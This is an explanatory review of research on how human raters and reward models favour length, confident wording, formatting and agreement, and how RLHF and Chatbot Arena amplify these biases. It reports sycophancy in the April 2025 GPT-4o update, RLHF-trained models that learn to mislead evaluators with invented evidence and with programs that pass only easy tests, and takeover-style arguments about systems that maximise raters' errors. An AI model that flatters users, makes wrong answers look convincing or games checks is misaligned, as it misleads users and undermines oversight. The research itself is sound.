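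In two other studies, people were more confident than their accuracy justified. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with several kinds of assistance. Even when they reached the wrong verdict, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retrieved passages made them more confident than a model's explanations did, so the effect isn't limited to AI-written explanations.

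By contrast, raters do not seem to favour padding. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested it with pairs of answers to everyday questions. GPT-4o lengthened an answer without changing anything else, then shortened the result, so that both versions were machine rewrites. Three raters compared the versions in each of 100 pairs. Excluding ties, the majority chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs. However, raters often disagreed. The published agreement rate of 71.9% counts a two-to-one vote as two thirds, which implies that all three raters agreed in only about 16% of pairs.

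These results may differ because the raters had different tasks. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed raters two versions side by side, which made it easy to see that the extra words added nothing, and asked which they preferred. Steyvers and colleagues showed people one explanation at a time and asked whether the answer was correct, which most of them couldn't judge. People plausibly rely on length when they cannot assess the content, but find extra length annoying if they can see it adds nothing. No experiment has varied both the task and the rater's knowledge to test this.

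### How often do people choose the longer answer now?

Ordinary answers of different lengths usually differ in content too. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements of 2,205 pairs of such answers in seven languages. Fifteen experienced annotators compared the answers on five criteria, checked facts where necessary and wrote a reason for every choice. They averaged 12 minutes per pair. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the longer answer. The figures are adjusted for ties, which pull them towards 50%.

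| Criterion | Average of seven languages | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 67.8% | 60.9% | 86.7% |
| Relevance | 65.4% | 58.6% | 85.6% |
| Naturalness | 59.4% | 49.9% | 84.2% |
| Truthfulness | 57.2% | 50.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 49.7% | 56.3% |

Annotators preferred the longer answer 60.2% of the time across all languages and criteria. Much of this moderate preference could be justified, because a longer answer is more likely to cover everything the user asked for, which is what the relevance criterion measures. In English, annotators tended to prefer the longer answer overall, but there is no sign that length made answers seem more truthful. The Hindi figure for truthfulness is harder to interpret because the longer Hindi answers might have been more accurate.

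Mikhailov and colleagues warn that they cannot separate length from content. They also cannot attribute the difference between English and Hindi to language alone, because the two sets of answers came from different models and covered different numbers of tasks. The English set is mostly older answers, including some from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Only one annotator judged each pair before a colleague or the project lead reviewed the work, so the study doesn't show how often two people would have agreed.

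The annotators preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another in only 10.2% of pairs. A general impression may have shaped every judgement, as in the test by Hosking and colleagues, but ties explain at least part of this consistency. The annotators declared a tie in 72.4% of truthfulness judgements and 94.6% of safety judgements, which left few chances for a conflict. On every criterion except safety, they also preferred the answer labelled A in 58% to 64% of the judgements that were not ties. Position may therefore be another cue, unless the better models supplied answer A more often.

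### Headings, lists and the votes on Chatbot Arena

Formatting sways raters much more than padding does. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o make answers more structured without otherwise changing them, and in 89.5% of pairs most raters preferred the structured version. They also examined 2,500 pairs from a preference dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer contained a list, that answer was the preferred one 65.5% of the time.

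Raters may have preferred the structured versions because they found them easier to read, which is a legitimate reason. They weren't asked in the experiment which version was more accurate.

Whether raters favor technical jargon depends on which answers are compared. In the training data, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time, but in the rewritten pairs, where jargon merely replaces plain words, raters preferred it only 20.9% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may come with expertise or detail that raters value. Reward models trained on ratings of those answers can then score the jargon itself too highly.

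Votes from the public are much more plentiful than controlled experiments. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. To turn votes into a ranking, the site gives each model a strength, β. The standard formula for the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. A computer finds the strengths that fit the votes best. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

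P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …)

Each *x* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and the corresponding γ is how strongly that feature affects votes. The method can estimate β and γ separately because raters compare the same two models many times, and the longer answer doesn't always come from the same model. If votes shift towards the longer answer, γ for length is positive.

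Suppose the length coefficient γ is 0.25 per unit. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is one unit longer would win 56% of the votes. Now suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time but typically writes answers that are two units longer. The log-odds of 60% are about 0.41, and subtracting 0.50 for the extra length leaves −0.09. At equal length, A would win only about 48% of the votes, so B would rank higher.

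*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, applied this method to length and formatting. Length had by far the largest effect. The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. These models are now outdated, but the changes show that style could account for much of a model's ranking.

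Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes how GPT-4o mini's high rank had puzzled people. Its author read through individual votes and noticed the model's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that its rival Claude refused slightly too many requests. Because refusals tend to be short, a dislike of refusals could look like a dislike of short answers, and style control might attribute some of it to length.

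LMArena, now called Arena, extended the method to emoji count and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, grading tone from very negative to very positive. It acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go with better answers. The same problem affects length. If a model writes more when it knows more, some of the apparent preference for length is a preference for knowledge. The votes also can't show whether users thought long answers were more accurate or simply enjoyed reading them.

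### Agreement with the user

Raters asked to judge whether an answer is correct or helpful may instead judge whether it agrees with them. AI researchers call an answer sycophantic if it tells users what they already believe at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between AI answers. They labelled the answers' features and estimated how each feature affected the chance of being chosen. Answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be chosen. They also found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

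The preference for agreement is not uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment collections, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. On average, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, and raters are not making a mistake when they prefer an answer that agrees with a user who is right. The study therefore supports only a narrower claim, that raters reward agreement too much in some kinds of conversation.

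Bharadwaj and colleagues made answers more agreeable while trying to keep the rest unchanged. Raters chose the agreeable version about half the time, so they showed no overall preference. But the raters judged replies to opinions the researchers had generated, such as the view that modern art is lazy. An answer that flattered the imaginary user might have contradicted the rater. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who rate replies to their own opinions, as users do on Chatbot Arena.

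The table gathers the main results on the four cues. The third column gives the easier question that raters may have answered.

| Cue | Question asked | Possible substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording | Does the answer contain a false statement? | Does it sound sure? | Hosking and colleagues: raters reported 2.2% for assertive answers and 7.1% for cautious ones; checks found 24.6% and 12.5% |
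| Longer explanation | How likely is the answer to be right? | How much explanation is there? | Steyvers and colleagues: higher confidence, but no better at telling right from wrong |
| Padding | Which answer is better? | Which is longer? | Bharadwaj and colleagues: raters chose the padded version in 33.7% of pairs |
| Headings and lists | Which answer is better? | Which looks better organised? | Bharadwaj and colleagues: raters chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs |
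| Agreement with the user | Which answer is better? | Which agrees with the user? | Bharadwaj and colleagues: about 50%, for opinions that were not the rater's own |

### Specialists judging research ideas

Specialists know more, but they too can face a question that nobody can answer from the text alone. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Forty-nine of them wrote research proposals, and a language model wrote others on the same topics. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing which came from the model. On a ten-point scale, they gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, but they rated the AI proposals slightly lower for feasibility.

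Longer or more polished writing is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had a model rewrite all the proposals in one style. This also removed some of the cues people use, often wrongly, to guess whether AI wrote a text. The difficulty was that reviewers had to judge from a plan alone how effective an idea would be, before anyone had tried it.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested the ideas by randomly assigning AI and human proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and then wrote a short paper. Other specialists reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

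One explanation is that the first reviewers, when asked how good an idea was, partly judged how original and exciting the plan sounded. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. A plan can be original and still fail, in which case a high score for novelty was correct. The final papers also gave reviewers new information, including experimental results and changes made along the way. Only 43 projects were carried out, so chance could also have affected the results. The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the comparison doesn't show how good today's AI proposals are, but it does show that specialists' scores for a plan can be a poor guide to how the finished work will compare.

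### When are length and confidence good guides?

Length is a fair guide to quality when the extra words add content the user needs. An answer that explains every step of a repair, for example, is longer and more useful than one that leaves steps out. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive, which is roughly the pattern one would want. Length becomes misleading when a system can produce longer answers without having more information to give.

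Confident wording is a good guide to accuracy if the system sounds sure when it is likely to be right and unsure when it isn't. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had some of the information needed for this, but their wording did not convey it. The probability that a model internally assigned to its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the model's ordinary explanation scored about 0.59 to 0.60.

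Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, because the wording they still relied on was now informative. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, since people can recognise that the model is probably wrong without knowing which answer is right. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not reliably better at judging the models' answers on it.

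These studies don't establish whether raters put too much trust in length and confidence when they judge answers from current models. Hosking and colleagues examined the relationship between confident wording and accuracy, but they used models from 2023 and answers whose tone they had deliberately changed. PRIMEAPE records which answers people prefer without independently checking the facts. Its 60.2% figure measures how often people choose the longer answer, and some unknown part of those choices reflects good judgement.

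## What happens when models are trained or ranked on flawed ratings?

Training can turn a small bias in people's ratings into a large one in the resulting model. To see how, it helps to know how developers convert ratings into scores. They mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Chatbot Arena's ranking formula applies it to whole AI systems, and reward models apply it to single answers. If answers A and B have scores u_A and u_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

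P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer whose score is 1 higher wins 73% of the time.

Now suppose that raters respond to a cue, such as confident wording, as well as to quality:

u = quality + b × cue

The number b is the weight raters give to a cue such as confidence, and raters with b = 0 judge quality alone. If b = 1, an answer that is 0.5 worse in quality but 1 unit more confident scores 0.5 higher and wins about 62% of comparisons. With b = 0 it would win about 38%. Adding raters only makes the estimate of the 62% more precise. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 comparisons and 1 point with 10,000. A reward model fitted to these comparisons will give the worse answer the higher score, and more data will make it do so more reliably.

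### How selection and training enlarge a bias

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the AI system writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that N = 16, b = 1, and quality and the cue vary independently across answers, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting on an unbiased rater's scores would raise quality by 1.77. The biased score is the sum of quality and the cue, and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The winner's score is therefore about 2.50 above average (1.41 × 1.77), with quality and the cue each contributing 1.25.

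A developer who looks only at the scores sees twice the real improvement. The answers still improve by about 71% as much as they would have with unbiased ratings, so flawed ratings can be well worth using. The loss is greater when the cue is easier to change than quality. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, point out that a model can change its formatting more easily than improve its content. If the cue varies twice as much as quality in the example, selection raises quality by only 0.79 and the cue by 3.16. Quality falls if high-scoring answers tend to be worse than average, as they might when flattery replaces a correction.

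RLHF can enlarge a bias further than this. Developers usually reward the model for high-scoring answers while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an ideal version of this training. This version multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(k × r), where r is the answer's reward and k is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

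Suppose a model is initially equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt, and the worse one has a reward 0.5 higher, as in the first example. Raters preferred the worse answer in 62% of comparisons, and values of k above 1 exaggerate that preference. The model gives the worse answer 62% of the time with k = 1, 88% with k = 4 and 99% with k = 10.

A model that rarely gives the worse answer before training changes less. If it starts at 1%, it reaches about 7% with k = 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is sure of the facts, whatever the user believes, is largely protected. Very strong training can still overcome this protection, and with k = 10 the same model would reach 60%. These figures come from an idealised calculation that real training only approximates.

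### How little biased data is enough?

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model learns to prefer bold text and lists. For each format, they removed every answer containing it from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except for the format, always marking the formatted version as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in new pairs of the same kind. An unbiased model would do so about half the time.

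| Biased pairs added | Prefers the version with a list | Prefers the version with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The 0.70% amounts to no more than about 500 pairs. This is a harsher test than ordinary ratings, because the added pairs were the only ones that contained the format and they all favoured it. In ordinary data, other comparisons would count against it. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a cue from very few consistent examples, but it doesn't show that 500 careless ratings would spoil a normal dataset.

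Models trained with these reward models picked up the bias and used more bold text and lists. The bias grew most when the model kept generating new answers for the reward model to score during training, because this gave it repeated chances to find what scored well. Even the reward model without added pairs led a model that already used both formats heavily to use them more.

### Reward models can be more biased than raters

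A reward model's biases can differ from those of human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested people and reward models on the same rewritten pairs. On average, the models scored the padded answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, and their choice of the better version often differed from the raters' choice. The choices largely matched for headings and lists. They differed most for jargon and for vague answers, which make many general claims and few specific ones. On those two features, the models' choices went against the majority of raters in more than half of the pairs.

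On average across the five features, raters were slightly less likely to choose an output that had the feature (correlation −0.12), while a reward model was clearly more likely to choose it (+0.36).

This probably happened because length and jargon often accompany useful content in ordinary training data. The reward model receives only the rater's choice, not the reason for it, so it can learn to reward length and jargon themselves. If so, even careful and accurate ratings can produce a biased reward model, and getting raters to disregard length would not be enough to fix it.

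Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to stop reward models from favouring unwanted features, such as length, vagueness and jargon, by adding new training pairs. When neither answer in a pair had the unwanted feature, they used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The preferred answer stayed the same, so the reward model was trained on examples in which the padded or vague answer lost. The model's disagreement with raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Performance on a standard test of reward models hardly changed.

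The remedy also overcorrected. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on headings and lists, which raters had liked, and from 40.6% to 44.4% on agreeing with the user. Penalizing a cue in every answer is a mistake when people have good reasons to want it in some. The study tested only the reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with the corrected ones would behave.

Zhang and colleagues tried deleting the suspect data by removing every pair in which an answer contained bold text or a list. They lost 57% of their data, and the reward model became worse at recognising good answers. A reward model that produces two scores worked better. One score is intended to follow quality and the other format, so a developer can leave out the format score. For lists, this reduced the preference for the formatted version from 92.5% to 54% without a loss of accuracy on other comparisons. Both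 methods require the developer to know in advance which cue to look for.

### The flattering GPT-4o

By April 2025, developers had known for years that models could be too agreeable. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

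OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI describes this as an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings-based reward.

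Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. Companies that run such trials look at thumbs ratings, which of two answers people choose, and how much people use the product. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will learn to flatter, and flattery will also help it do well in the trial. The testers noticed something because they were judging the model in another way. Users may not have made any error. They aren't told whether a thumbs-up should mean that an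 answer is accurate, gives good advice or is enjoyable, and a person may enjoy an answer that is bad for them.

The same reward model can make a chatbot more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. In roughly 30% to 40% of cases, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Best-of-N sampling then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

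Answers that correct the user can earn a higher average reward even when raters prefer agreement in a small majority of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward depends on the average log-odds, in which very one-sided results count heavily. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the comparisons in nine out of ten pairs of answers to a prompt, but only 1% in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are about −0.09, so correction gets the higher average reward because raters reject the dangerous answer so firmly.

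Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person may share the answer's mistake. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT and votes on Chatbot Arena both come from the person who wrote the prompt. Nobody has yet tested the idea by having prompt writers and independent raters judge the same answers.

### Do models learn to make wrong answers convincing?

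If raters can't check an answer, training might reward a model for making its mistakes harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models, now long out of date. One read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice, while the other wrote programs.

For the story questions, Wen and colleagues ran separate experiments with two reward models they had trained, one on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

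Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the story answers. They had the full text and three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

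| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | People's judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

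After RLHF, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. Lower effort by the evaluators doesn't explain this, because readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. After RLHF, the story model invented evidence that fitted its answer better and contradicted itself less. Faulty programs written before RLHF usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, whereas some written after it passed every test the evaluator tried.

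However, the training setup had serious faults. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the reward models for the story task received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. The model in training received only the beginning of each story, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened texts lacked the information needed to answer the question. In the post's repeat of the training, the model ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

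They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

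The critics repeated only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward and used no human evaluators, so their work doesn't show whether people would still accept more wrong answers from the corrected model. Their objections to the programming experiment are weaker. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often can't read everything either.

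That defence is reasonable for some rating work; the rater with the cardiology question, for example, also had no access to the facts that would settle it. But the paper presented its setup as ordinary RLHF, and a developer who wanted accurate answers about stories would normally give the models the text. The experiment is best taken as evidence of what can happen when the reward cannot track correctness. The corrected version suggests that the same method can improve accuracy considerably when the reward can track correctness.

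### Llama 4 and the private entries on Chatbot Arena

Flawed ratings can also distort the rankings companies use to advertise their models. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced a score that put an experimental version of its Maverick model in second place on Chatbot Arena. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it was not the one the public could download. LMArena, which ran the site, said Meta should have made this clearer. It published a sample of the votes, changed its rules and found that style and tone had contributed to the result. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena added it to the site.

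Later that month Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of LMArena's practices. They reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and they objected that a company could test many models and publish only the best score. LMArena denied that this was unfair, arguing that developers decide for themselves how many models to submit.

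Picking the highest-scoring of many variants can raise a score through luck or through voters' taste in style. If 27 equally good variants have scores with a random error of 10 points each, the highest will on average be about 20 points too high. New votes on the chosen variant would remove this advantage. But if the variants differ in how chatty or enthusiastic they are, and voters like that, the chosen variant will keep its advantage however many new votes come in. The score then correctly measures what voters prefer, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of how capable the model is.

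### Will a model learn the raters' errors as its goal?

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a system that learns perfectly from human feedback will learn a goal that includes the raters' errors, because those errors are regular and predictable and nothing in the ratings marks them as mistakes. He concludes that a sufficiently powerful system that maximised this goal would be deadly, because the outcomes with the highest ratings would not be the ones people actually want.

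The first part of the argument fits the evidence well. In the Bradley-Terry example, a perfectly fitted reward model has the raters' bias, and Zhang and colleagues showed how few consistent examples a reward model needs. Errors without a pattern are different. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small reward model trained on HH-RLHF, the public collection of human choices, and found that it still scored the answer people had rejected higher in 26% of pairs.

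GPT-4 also labelled the pairs independently. It agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched that choice both before and after this training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had matched it neither time. Some of the human choices in that second group were probably mistakes that the reward model had not learned, although the two AI systems could also share a bias. The reward model did learn consistent human preferences. It gave eloquent text 0.81 points more than other text, compared with 2.09 points for harmless text, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2.

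One reply to Yudkowsky is that these errors can be corrected because they are regular. If a developer knows that raters favour a cue, it can measure the effect and subtract it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. They haven't tested the penalty, and it requires a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The reply is weak for errors that nobody has identified, which worry Yudkowsky most.

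Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, responded to a related claim in the same essay, that people could not check an advanced system's work. He argued that in almost every field of research, checking a result is much easier than producing it. The experiment by Wen and colleagues partly supports both sides. Readers with three minutes accepted most of the wrong answers after RLHF, but the correct answers in the dataset came from people who had as much time as they wanted. For those questions, at least, the difficulty was the time needed to check. Experiments with small models can't show whether people could check the work of a system far more capable than themselves.

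Developers also limit how far training maximises ratings, by penalising large departures from the original model and combining several rewards. These limits reduce the damage from a biased reward, but the GPT-4o update shows that developers can accidentally undo them by changing the mix of rewards.

### What can developers use instead?

Developers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests or a proof that a proof checker accepts. A rater's taste for confident wording then doesn't affect the reward. The check must still cover what matters. Wen and colleagues' programming reward required passing only two easy tests, so the model could earn it with faulty programs.

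When no program can check an answer, developers can have another AI model grade it, often using a written rubric. This replaces the raters' biases with the grader's. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs that were otherwise identical. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI graders chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Asking the grader to score specific qualities separately may help. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in a dataset where GPT-4 had scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and obedience to instructions separately, though that dataset also differed from the others in other ways.

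Developers still use human preferences to train models. Shapira and colleagues described learning a reward from comparisons as standard practice in 2026. OpenAI said in 2025 that its rewards took account of whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published guidelines and liked by users, but it did not say how much each counted. Without such figures from developers, outsiders can't tell how strongly current models depend on human ratings. Those ratings are hardest to replace for tone, tact and personal advice, where no test can establish the right answer.

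## How do experts and users misjudge what AI systems can do now?

A rater judges one answer at a time, but someone deciding whether to give an AI system a job has to predict how it will do on tasks they have never seen it attempt. A few good or bad answers are rarely enough to predict that. People are used to judging one another from small samples of behaviour, so they may expect of the system what they would expect of a person who had given the same answers.

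### Performance and competence

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) distinguishes performance, which is success at a particular task, from competence, which is the wider ability one would expect of a person who succeeded at it. By 2015, for example, dozens of chess programs that ran on laptops outranked every human player in history, but they couldn't explain why a type of move was good or teach it to anyone, as a human player can.

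Brooks returned to the subject in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, where he describes how well people can infer someone's wider competence from one performance. A tourist who gets clear directions from a stranger can reasonably ask her how to pay on the bus too. Someone who can say that a photo shows people playing Frisbee can also say whether a three-month-old could join in. The image-labelling programs of the time couldn't answer such questions. Today's models can, but people can still be wrong to make this inference about any system, however capable, whose abilities go together differently from a person's.

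Brooks concluded that people overestimate machines, but the same habit can also make them underestimate machines. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) notes that ChatGPT passed an exam from a Wharton MBA course but failed to count the r's in "strawberry". Someone who saw only the failure might not trust it with anything harder.

### What do people infer from a single answer?

Brooks gave examples but no measurements. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise. People recruited online estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks, from law and literature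 to logic puzzles.

When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. Those who did changed it mainly when the questions seemed related. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry was likely to change expectations about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom did not affect expectations about arithmetic. To get enough useful data, the researchers then favoured pairs likely to change people's minds, so the full collection overstates how often people generalise.

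People generalised in consistent ways, as they must if their errors are to be systematic. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from the text of two questions whether people would revise their estimate. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT gave the first pair a higher score 81% of the time. A method that used only whether the AI system's answer was right did so 60% of the time.

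Wrong answers influenced people's expectations of a model more than right ones did. For 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted that people would revise their expectations with an average probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. In one example, seeing a model correctly answer an easy question about colour would hardly change people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but seeing it get the easy question wrong would be more likely to change them. These figures are predictions from a model of people's behaviour, and Vafa and colleagues warn that the pattern in the examples doesn't hold everywhere.

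Because people choose what to use a model for, a better model can give them worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may assume it can do all three. If she gives it equal numbers of each kind of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong, while someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

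Vafa and colleagues tested for this by comparing predictions of what people expect with the actual answers of eight models, all now superseded. For users who would rely on a model if they thought it more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.466. For users who would rely on a model only if they were 99% sure it was right, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca scored 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

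This result shows that people can't easily foresee where a strong model will fail, but it doesn't show that cautious users would come to more harm with GPT-4 than with Alpaca. At the 99% threshold, the formula puts nearly all the weight on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly 1 minus people's average confidence on those questions. That average was therefore a little over 60% for both models. The formula also divides by the number of wrong answers, weighted in the same way, so making fewer mistakes barely raises GPT-4's score.

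### Is a task that is hard for people also hard for AI?

Vafa and colleagues did not ask anyone to make the same predictions about a person, so they couldn't tell whether people were judging the model as they would judge a human. Dreyfuss and Raux collected predictions about both, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. One group then predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on a problem, and a separate group predicted how ChatGPT would do.

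ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people. Its success had no relation to how hard people found a problem, but participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' predicted chance of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They relied on human difficulty about half as strongly for the AI as for a person, which suggests that they only partly replaced the question of how hard a problem is for AI with the question of how hard it is for people.

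Participants also drew conclusions from ChatGPT's answers as teachers do from pupils'. They lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one. This makes sense for pupils. Suppose strong pupils fail an easy problem 2% of the time and weak pupils 20%, while on a hard problem the rates are 50% and 80%. A weak pupil is then ten times as likely as a strong one to fail the easy problem, but only 1.6 times as likely to fail the hard one, so failing the easy problem is much stronger evidence of weakness. By the same reasoning, solving the hard problem is stronger evidence of ability. But how hard a problem was for humans did not predict how well ChatGPT would do on it.

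Nobody had told the participants this, and they could reasonably guess that problems that are hard for people are hard for an AI too. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people rely on human difficulty because they lack better information. A further experiment therefore gave people a chance to learn. They decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and found out after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both.

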